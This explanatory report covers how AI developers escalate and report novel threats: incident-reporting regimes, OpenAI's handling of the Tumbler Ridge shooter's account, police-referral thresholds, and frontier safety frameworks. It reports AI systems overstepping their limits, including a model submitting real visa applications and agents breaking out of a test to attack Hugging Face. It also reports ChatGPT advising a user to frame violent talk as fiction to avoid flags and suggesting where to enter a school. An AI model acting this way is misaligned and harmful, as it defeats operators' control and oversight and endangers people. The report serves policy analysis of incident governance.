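# How AI developers escalate and report novel threats

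## What is a novel threat, and who has to be told about it?

In AI safety, a novel threat is a danger that has no settled category, test or response plan when someone first sees it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are often the first to see one because they test models before release and can observe how people use them afterwards. The sign may be a test result showing that a model has gained a dangerous ability, user conduct such as apparent planning for violence, or an unauthorised action by the model itself.

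In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available AI models could power a worm, a malicious program that spreads from machine to machine. The worm could change its strategy as it spread (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). The models were already public when the university researchers made this discovery, so no developer could have contained the danger by delaying a release.

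In 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers examined it. In a letter to the Canadian minister Evan Solomon, OpenAI wrote that it closed the account that June but did not identify "credible and imminent planning" that would have justified telling the police. Eight months after the closure, the account's holder killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since apologised for the company's failure to alert the police, DW reported.

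Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in October 2026 that one of its models had acted without authorisation during a test. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

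### Why novelty makes reporting hard

Most organisations already have a procedure for cyberattacks, which starts from the system that was attacked. The visa applications fit that procedure badly, because the State Department said its systems were never compromised. A category for such events arrived only in mid-October 2026, when the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The guidance defines an "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. This is an incident in which one or more AI agents, meaning models equipped with tools to act on their own, take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task or on human oversight. The definition excludes cases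 where an attacker tricks the agent into the action.

A control incident originates with an AI system, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets an information system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or contacts outsiders without permission may cause a control incident without breaking into anything.

Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, disputes that the test failures of 2026 were so new, arguing that faulty test environments caused them and that cybersecurity standards that are years old would have prevented them. This may well be right about the cause, and the agencies' guidance tends to support it by recommending good engineering practice and advising developers to expect agents to find misconfigurations often. But the guidance also counts an agent's exploitation of human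 error as a possible control incident, so a familiar fault can produce an event that older reporting forms do not cover. Thallam too considers a federal incident-reporting regime a plausible remedy.

A warning also needs somebody whose job is to deal with it. An agent may run on one company's model, inside a second company's product and on a third company's servers. NIST gathered more than 400 people in May 2026 to discuss managing AI incidents, and its bulletin on the results, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as future work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the workshop also identified a need for contracts with firmer terms on incident notices and vendors' duties. A White House task force did not assign anyone to design a process for developers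 to flag incidents until mid-October 2026, when it gave the job to the defence official Emil Michael. Four weeks later the task force was still discussing progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

Developers usually have to decide whether to warn others before they know how severe a threat is. OpenAI's reviewers had to judge the Tumbler Ridge account on what they could see in June 2025. Other signs of the attacker's interest in violence were on the gaming platform Roblox and a website devoted to gore. With agents, the difficulty is partly technical. An AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, and failures may unfold faster than people can react. NIST's workshop report, as quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response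 Road Map*, concluded that conventional response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. In their guidance, the agencies ask developers to set severity scores before an incident, but they also list severity scoring among the areas that need more work.

### Sharing, reporting and response

People in the field often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum distinguished between them in a May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

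Information sharing is continuous and runs in many directions among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It is meant for collective learning and prevention, so it needs no triggering event, and it is usually voluntary (the Forum's members have had a sharing agreement since March 2025). Incident reporting begins after an event that meets set criteria. A company formally notifies a designated authority within a fixed period, normally because a law or an order requires it, and the authority can then see what is going wrong across the industry. Incident response happens in real time, starting when someone identifies the incident, and aims to contain it and repair the damage. The developer's own technical, legal and security staff lead the response with the affected parties and, where necessary, outside forensic experts or government agencies. They all exchange information in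 whichever direction the work requires.

Suppose an agent under test takes passwords from another company's server. The developer's engineers shut the agent down and help the other company cancel the passwords (response). If the event meets a legal definition, the developer's lawyers notify the authority (reporting). Once the engineers understand how the agent got out, they can describe the gap to other developers (sharing), who look for it in their own test environments.

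The distinction matters because a company will contribute less to a sharing forum if its contributions can trigger a legal duty to report. Requiring a finished analysis of the cause by the deadline will make reports unreliable. An authority that receives notices may still lack the staff to act on them. The Frontier Model Forum made the same points to the NIST workshop and added that it takes no part in mandatory reporting.

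### Thresholds, false alarms and near misses

An escalation threshold is the stated condition at which a sign must go to someone with more authority, inside or outside the company. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reported that OpenAI's threshold for a referral to the police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". False alarms, which are warnings about dangers that turn out not to exist, also harm people. OpenAI said it held back because of the distress an unannounced police visit can cause and the loss of privacy. For the same quality of evidence, a lower threshold catches more real dangers but produces more false alarms.

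A near miss, unlike a false alarm, involves real danger. In the ordinary sense, it is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The agencies' guidance instead defines an "SI control near-miss" as an occurrence that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but stopped short of one. The test is whether control was lost, regardless of whether harm followed. The visa applications could count as a near miss in the ordinary sense and, if the model's actions were "significant", as a full incident under the guidance. The definition leaves the meaning of "significant" to judgement.

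The Frontier Model Forum and GovAI, a research organisation, disagree about whether companies should have to report near misses. The Forum prefers voluntary channels because broad legal duties could make serious reports harder to spot and discourage companies from volunteering early signs. GovAI's policy brief of September 2026, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends making near misses reportable by law. It notes that although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, the public learned of the year's incidents from independent research, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, and it published its brief before that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Its concern about the volume of reports is reasonable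 but is still a prediction. There is already evidence of slow voluntary disclosure, since CNA reported that developers often revealed such breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. That evidence does not show whether an authority could handle a large number of near-miss reports.

### Who can act on a warning

Who should receive a report depends on what still needs to be done about the threat. Several of the entries below follow the agencies' practices on reporting and recovery, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises. Others are based on the recipient's ordinary powers.

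| Recipient | What it can do with a warning |
|---|---|
| Senior management | Halt a training run, test or release, and decide when it may resume |
| Police | Assess a threat to people, investigate and intervene |
| Regulators | Demand further information, enforce the law and revise standards |
| Government testing institutes | Run further tests and consult specialists in security or public health |
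| Security researchers | Check the developer's account and look for the same weakness elsewhere |
| Software maintainers | Repair the flaw that a model found or exploited |
| Rival developers | Test their own models for the same ability or failure, and strengthen safeguards |
| Incident responders | Reconstruct events from timelines and transcripts, and contain the damage |
| Affected organisations | Search their systems, cancel stolen credentials and protect their customers |
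| The public | Take precautions and judge whether companies and governments acted properly |

The agencies ask developers to notify affected organisations, including those whose systems an agent only passed through on the way to its target. But a warning can also go to too many people. The Frontier Model Forum observes that vague mandates lead companies to share low-value material without context, while information fails to reach those who most need it because nobody is assigned to receive it.

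### The case for reporting

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for such reporting. Developers know the most about what their models can do and how they fail. Governments need that knowledge to decide what to regulate, and other developers need it to test for the same dangers, but neither can easily get it on their own. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act, for instance, did not address foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many AI products rest. Public records did not fill the gap either. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports at the time, but it covered tangible harm from AI systems already in use and left out vulnerabilities, near misses and expected risks.

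Kolt and colleagues expect reporting to make developers better informed and also more careful, because outside experts could check their safety claims. Under their proposal, details of training methods, computing resources and planned uses would go only to government. Evidence of dangerous abilities, incidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. Evidence of a dangerous ability might be a test result showing that a model can teach someone to make a controlled pathogen, or that it can find flaws and turn them into working cyberattacks. An incident report would describe the hazardous use without disclosing the model's design or training data. To prevent free-riding, developers would receive such reports only if they contributed their own.

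Under the scheme, a government body that receives warnings must be able to keep secrets, understand the technical material, respond with legal authority and act impartially. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that building these abilities together will take time and talent. They suggest that different agencies may suit different warnings, with cybersecurity and biosecurity bodies each receiving warnings in their own field.

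Developers have reasons not to report threats. A report may expose trade secrets, damage a company's reputation or help someone to sue it, while a competitor that reports nothing avoids these risks. A legal duty to disclose test results could deter a company from testing rigorously, because it would not have to report a danger it never looked for. The report may also be hazardous if it reaches someone who wants to use the ability it describes. Proposed remedies include legal protection for companies that report in good faith, penalties for misreporting, and anonymous reports to other developers, though readers may still recognise a company by the tests it ran.

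This proposal was untested, but events in 2026 provided some evidence for its central claim. Matias and Zhang write that after OpenAI's breakout became known, other developers quickly identified similar incidents of their own that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. They knew where to look because of OpenAI's case. But in November 2026, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report after a breakout. Kolt and colleagues had also left the timing open. Developers could be required to report by a date, such as a set number of weeks before release, or when a model reaches a certain level of ability or risk. The second option would be tied more closely to the danger but, as they note, may be harder to define.

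## When should a company report a user to the police?

OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025 but did not call the police, because its reviewers judged that the evidence fell below the company's threshold for doing so. Every developer that monitors conversations for signs of violence has to decide how much evidence is enough to report a user. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a simple rule for this. The same rule can apply to alarms about a model's own conduct, although those usually need to go to a manager who can stop the work.

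### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability p that a user is planning a real attack. If the user is innocent, a report does an amount of harm C, through the distress of a police visit and the loss of privacy. If the threat is real, a report averts an amount of harm B. The police may arrive too late or find no grounds to act, so B is the harm of the attack multiplied by the chance that they stop it in time. The expected benefit of reporting is p × B, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Reporting is the better choice when

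p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C/(B + C).

The threshold for reporting a user to the police should normally be much lower than a 50% chance that the threat is real, because a mass shooting is far worse than a needless police visit. A 50% threshold would be right only if a false report did as much harm as a true report prevented.

Estimating p is harder. Attackers are so rare that even an accurate classifier, a program that sorts conversations into suspicious and harmless ones, will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, that 10 of the account holders are planning an attack, and that its classifier catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then read every flagged conversation and pass on 90% of the real cases and 1% of the innocent ones.

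| Stage | Planning an attack | Innocent | Share planning an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 10 | 9,999,990 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Passed on by reviewers | about 8 | about 100 | 7.5% |

If B is 50 times C, the company should report when p is above 1/51, or about 2%. Forwarding everything the classifier flags would therefore do more harm than good, but forwarding the cases that reviewers pass on would be worthwhile, even though more than nine in ten of the people reported would be innocent. If reviewers can tell strong cases from weak ones, they should apply the 2% threshold to each case, since an average of 7.5% may include many accounts that almost certainly pose no real threat.

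The result depends on how B, the benefit of reporting a planner, compares with C, the harm of reporting an innocent person. The company would report about 12 innocent people for each planner, so reporting the whole group is justified only if B is more than about 12 times C. If the police are only a fifth as likely to stop an attack as the company assumed, B falls from 50 to 10 times C, the threshold for reporting rises to about 9%, and the same reports are no longer justified. C may also be larger than a company expects if the police arrive armed or detain the wrong person.

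The example also assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent of the classifier's, so that reviewers are no more likely to misjudge an innocent conversation if the classifier flagged it. This is doubtful, because both judge the same words, and a realistic crime story may mislead both. If reviewers forwarded 10% of the innocent flagged accounts instead of 1%, the company would report about 1,000 innocent people to the police along with the 8 planners. Fewer than 1% of the reports would then be about real threats, which is below the threshold. Evidence that is more independent of the conversation, such as earlier threats or access to guns, is often in police files that the company cannot see.

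OpenAI's threshold required a risk to be imminent as well as credible. Waiting for signs of imminence makes a reported threat more likely to be real, but it leaves the police less time, which reduces B. The shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 shows how little time there can be. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter's harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on chat logs obtained by its reporter, describes the accused student asking questions about firearms and mass shootings for nearly three hours that morning. The last question, about a shotgun's safety catch, came about three minutes before the attack. The student, who has pleaded not guilty to murder, had sent more than 6,600 messages over the previous year, and dozens of conversations showed loneliness, suicidal thoughts and a preoccupation with extremist violence. Those earlier messages were weaker evidence of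 a plan but left far more time to act.

### The Tumbler Ridge decision

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT, and an automated system flagged the messages. About a dozen OpenAI employees then discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report based on accounts from unnamed people familiar with the matter. Some employees read the messages as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged their managers to alert the police, but managers decided against it, the Journal reported.

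OpenAI confirmed the main points to the Associated Press, saying it had considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and had banned it for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. The company contacted the RCMP after the shooting.

It is less certain what the reviewers saw, because OpenAI has not published the conversations. Mother Jones reported in September 2026 that the banned account had sought advice about mass killings at a famous real shopping mall. If this is right, the reviewers had seen a possible target, which makes their conclusion that there was no credible planning harder to defend, although naming a place in a violent fantasy does not prove a plan. CityNews' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026)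 reports that the magazine did not disclose its sources and that OpenAI did not answer questions about the article.

The ban, which may look like a moderate alternative to calling the police, did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. OpenAI told the Canadian government that it has a system for detecting banned users who return, but that it found a second account only after the attacker's name became public. In November a Mother Jones reporter who had reviewed material from the chat history described repeated conversations between June 2025 and February 2026 about building and using firearms. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) also repeats an earlier finding that ChatGPT had suggested presenting violent talk as fiction to avoid another flag. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions.

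On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home and six people at the local secondary school, then died by suicide. Nobody can say whether a report eight months earlier would have prevented this. Mint's *Canada school shooting* reports that the police had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had taken guns, which they later returned. They had also detained the teenager more than once for a mental-health assessment. A warning from OpenAI might have changed how the police judged that history, or it might have added little, since they already had grounds for concern and had acted on them.

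OpenAI may have been right in June 2025 that no attack was imminent. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a person in Washington State on a charge of conspiring with the attacker. The alleged advice and payments took place in the six months before the shooting, beginning about two months after the ban. The accused has pleaded not guilty. If the planning started that late, the reviewers applied their threshold correctly, and the fault lay in the threshold itself, which excluded serious dangers with no known date.

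Altman apologised to the town in April 2026, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. Victims' families have filed seven lawsuits accusing OpenAI of wrongful death, negligence, and aiding and abetting the attack. British Columbia filed its own suit in California on 21 September 2026, alleging that the company should have alerted the police. The province wants OpenAI to pay for mental-health services and a replacement for the demolished school, and to release the chat logs, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*.

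Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, said that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with her government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The RCMP has said that every company that received a legal request from its investigators complied, so the police may have material that the province does not. Sharma's party has since lost a provincial election, and she has called on the incoming premier to confirm that he will continue the case (CityNews, 2026, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’*). The claims remain allegations, and Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, cautions against assuming that a chatbot caused the attack or that one report would certainly have stopped it.

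### The dispute inside OpenAI

The Tumbler Ridge decision was part of a wider disagreement. In the summer of 2025, staff from OpenAI's investigations, operations, product policy and legal teams met to review about 10 cases and agree on criteria for referrals. The company was then referring roughly 15 to 30 cases a year. The investigators wanted to refer far more, while the legal team argued for more user privacy, reportedly echoing views that Altman had expressed internally. This account, relayed by Mint, also comes from the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources.

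In one of the cases, OpenAI told the police about a Tennessee teenager whose chats looked like preparation for a school attack. In another, it did not report a Texas teenager who role-played an attack on his own school for hours at a time and had uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself holding a gun. ChatGPT reportedly continued the role-play and suggested where to enter. Employees know of no violence by the Texas teenager since.

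That outcome does not show that OpenAI was right not to report the student. A company with a 2% threshold would expect most people just above it never to attack anyone, so both sides would have predicted a peaceful outcome. The Texas student had named a place and appeared to have access to a weapon, which looks like a strong case for a report under the expected-cost rule. The reviewers may have known things that made the case weaker.

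The small number of referrals partly supports the investigators. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, and a company that reports at most 30 of its users in a year is probably reporting only when it is nearly certain. For an attack that could kill many people, the rule would justify reports on much weaker evidence. But nobody knows how many users were planning violence, so the small number of referrals cannot prove that the threshold was too high.

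### The case against reporting more often

A wrongful report can cause the distress and loss of privacy that OpenAI cited, and it may also be hard to undo. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, points to parents whom automated systems reported for photographing their child in the bath, and to innocent travellers who struggled to get off no-fly lists. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he expects stricter reporting to lead to more wrongful flags.

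Companies already report some offences in bulk. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. The material itself is often the offence in those cases, and software can match an image against known illegal ones. A violent conversation is usually lawful, and its danger depends on what the writer intends to do next, so bulk reporting of such conversations would probably have a much higher error rate.

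A case in Brazil shows how much a report can harm its subject. OpenAI passed information about a 36-year-old farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to the Brazilian justice ministry. The man was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before a conditional release in August 2026, Rijo (2026) writes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The report may have saved a child's life if the plan was real, but otherwise it did far more harm than an unexpected visit would have. Investigators need both sides of a conversation to tell a plan from a role-play that the chatbot encouraged.

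Reporting may also change the behaviour of people no company would report. Privacy advocates worry that users who know about the monitoring will stop speaking openly on sensitive subjects, according to Breezy Scroll. This could affect many people. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 1.2 million people a week had conversations with ChatGPT that suggested they were considering suicide, according to Briefly's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. If fear of the police silenced one in a thousand of them (an invented rate), about 1,200 people a week would lose an outlet. A reviewer who applies the expected-cost rule case by case will miss this harm, because it comes from the policy as a whole and not from any single report.

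If fear of being reported stops users from confiding in a chatbot, the harm depends on how much those conversations would have helped them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes how ChatGPT directs suicidal users to crisis lines, but the company acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken over long exchanges. It also states that OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. Clearly publicizing that self-harm and violence are handled differently might reassure some users. The risk that users will stop confiding is a reasonable argument for treating the two differently, but a much weaker argument against reporting someone who has described a plan to kill others.

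### OpenAI's current policy

In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI's public policy was that it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The version of April 2026, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), is firmer: the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk. A case now passes through several stages:

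1. Automated systems, including classifiers and models that reason about a conversation, search for signs of violence.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged material in context, along with any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate it.
3. A smaller number of cases get a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the risk against structured criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
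4. If the risk meets the threshold, OpenAI notifies the police.

OpenAI still uses the words "imminent" and "credible", but it has changed how it applies them. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before reviewers can find an imminent risk. OpenAI told the Canadian government that under the new criteria it would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police. The change is substantial because people who intend violence have little reason to give a chatbot a complete plan. But it also leaves more to individual reviewers' judgement, and outsiders cannot see the structured criteria that are supposed to keep those judgements consistent.

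Some other responses do less harm when they are mistaken. ChatGPT can alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's, and OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it will also be able to end a conversation in which someone keeps returning to violence. The expected-cost rule supports a lower threshold for such responses because C is smaller. B may be smaller too, because a determined attacker can ignore these measures or go elsewhere.

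OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, at least 25 times its previous annual rate. The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo points out that it did not break them down by country, type of threat or result. Looser criteria were bound to increase referrals, so outsiders cannot tell from the increase alone whether the additional cases were real. They would also need to know what the police found in each case and what later happened with users whom reviewers had decided not to report. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including either kind of information.

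The final decision appears to rest partly with lawyers. Brian Fishman, who heads strategic risks policy at OpenAI, told Britain's Southport Inquiry in November 2026 that experts on the legal team make the judgements, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. The inquiry follows the murder of three girls in north-west England in 2024. Fishman also said that the referral process had improved since Tumbler Ridge. If the Wall Street Journal's account is right, the legal team had argued for fewer referrals, so how often the company calls the police will not depend on the published criteria alone.

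Other developers face the same decision. The inquiry examined a list of more than 30 attacks and plots in which people had allegedly used AI for help, involving 11 models. In February 2026, OpenAI offered to work with the rest of the industry on best practices for police referrals. Until developers or legislators agree on a common standard, the same conversation could lead to a police visit on one service and a closed account on another.

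### Canada's response

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting. Ministers left the meeting disappointed, and the justice minister threatened legislation, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. OpenAI then promised the government that it would give Canadian police a direct point of contact, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds in its automated systems. Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan.

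In March he asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and decide again whether the RCMP should see it, as Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. This was sensible. OpenAI had written on 26 February that it began refining its criteria "several months ago", which suggests at least some of the changes came before the shooting. If the company had applied the new criteria to accounts it had already closed, it might have reported Van Rootselaar in time. A developer that lowers its threshold should therefore review the cases that fell just short of the old one.

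By September, OpenAI was in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre and had undertaken a review of past cases. Solomon's office still considered it too early to call these steps sufficient, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute was reviewing OpenAI's practices, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*.

The government's main legislative answer is Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026. The bill would require chatbot companies to act responsibly, reduce the risk of harmful content, and have crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. A new Digital Safety Commission would oversee the rules. The law firm Osler, in *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, expects the bill to cover general-purpose assistants as well as products sold as companions. Bruno describes the crisis duty as requiring the chatbot to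 interrupt certain conversations and direct the user to human help. That might reach a person in despair, but it would not alert the police. Any duty to notify regulators is also separate.

British Columbia was disappointed that Bill C-34 did not go further, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). David Eby, then the province's premier, had called in March for a national standard on reporting problematic conversations. After the Mother Jones article in September, Attorney General Niki Sharma also asked for changes to the Criminal Code that would make companies answerable for what their AI systems do. Robert Diab, a law professor, thinks such changes are unnecessary because existing offences and the duties in Bill C-34 would give prosecutors adequate tools, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety,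 Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). The bill was still before Parliament at the end of September. Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner opposes broader monitoring and told The Logic that Canadians should not have to give up civil liberties, particularly free speech, to be safe online.

Bruno opposes requiring companies to report every disturbing conversation, because that would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. He also opposes letting a company use a threshold that nobody outside it can examine. He would give the regulator the power and expertise to inspect a company's evidence that its safeguards work, and give users a fair way to challenge decisions. For police referrals, inspectors could sample cases from both sides of the threshold and compare the reviewers' judgements with what the police later learned. They could then estimate how often the company reports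 innocent people and how often it misses real threats. Parliament or the regulator would still have to decide how many false reports are acceptable for each attack prevented.

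## How do developers decide that a model's abilities are dangerous enough to escalate?

To find dangerous abilities before anyone tries to misuse them, developers compare a new model's test results with the thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy that describes which abilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

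### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the whole process. For biological weapons, it works roughly as follows:

1. Staff describe a threat scenario, meaning a way in which a model could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In one scenario, a person with only basic technical training makes a known pathogen.
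2. They set a capability threshold. A model reaches the level called High if it gives such a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
3. They test the model on each stage of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release. The automated tests have "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, because an attacker may find a way around refusals.
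4. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper study such as a laboratory trial.
5. If the model has crossed, staff report on how it could still cause harm and how well the safeguards work. The group then recommends whether to release it.
6. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. A committee of the board can review it, and the board can reverse it.
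7. OpenAI publishes its results and reasoning with each major release, leaving out details it considers sensitive.

Developers can rarely decide from a test score alone. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it meets new laws, notes that some tests can help rule out an ability but cannot prove that a model has it. A model that answers every question about laboratory methods may still be unable to guide a novice through a real experiment. A low score is not conclusive either, because the same model may later do more with better tools. The reviewers therefore make what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment" about all the evidence.

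This process works best for dangers that someone has already imagined. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the resulting harm would be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A novel threat may not be measurable yet. OpenAI keeps a separate list of abilities that need more research, but someone has to think of an ability before it can be added. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve companies' frameworks, and most scored close to zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

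### Thresholds for ability and thresholds for risk

OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, whereas other industries often limit the probability of harm. In US aviation, for instance, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls such a limit a risk threshold. For AI, a risk threshold might require that a model not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a given number of percentage points.

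Risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds because they are defined by the harm people want to avoid. The same ability can be very dangerous or nearly harmless, depending on the safeguards and on how many people want to misuse it. Setting a risk limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

But a risk threshold works only as well as a company can estimate the risk. Suppose a government will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model enables a biological attack. If 20 groups attempt an attack each year and the model would raise each group's chance of success by half a percentage point, the added risk is about 10% a year. Safeguards would have to prevent 99.9% of that risk to meet the government's limit. If only two groups make an attempt, preventing 99% would be enough. Nobody knows how many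 groups there are, so a company could assume the lower number to justify safeguards that let through ten times as much risk.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds, which are easier to test. They consider training compute, the amount of computation used to build a model, a very imperfect proxy for risk. It is useful mainly for choosing which models to examine, which is how the EU's AI Act uses it.

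Companies have largely adopted the second half of this advice. Every framework in METR's original comparison, from August 2024, used capability thresholds. But Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, because the frameworks often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them. Outsiders can therefore ask whether a model has crossed a company's threshold, but they have little basis for judging whether the threshold is set at the right level.

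### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise

OpenAI's framework defines two levels of dangerous capability. A High model makes existing kinds of severe harm significantly more likely, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and it needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

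In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is rated Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also rated Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems, given only a broad goal.

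The chief executive has a lot of power over this process. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without it. The company's specialist staff may have lost influence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Anthropic has one threshold for models that can help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and another for models that can help with novel ones (CB-2). Its policy originally matched levels of ability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and if it lacks a significant lead over its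 competitors, it no longer promises to pause.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centres on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for safety work, and Risk Reports, which outsiders may review. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that flexibility is the new policy's basic principle and that the change broke promises people had relied on. The new policy does offer more outside scrutiny in one respect. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able since April 2026 to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. These reviews can expose a bad decision, but they don't limit the company's choices in advance as a promise to pause would have.

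Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Its 2025 framework also has alert thresholds, which signal that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses it and prepares a response, which its internal governance bodies review.

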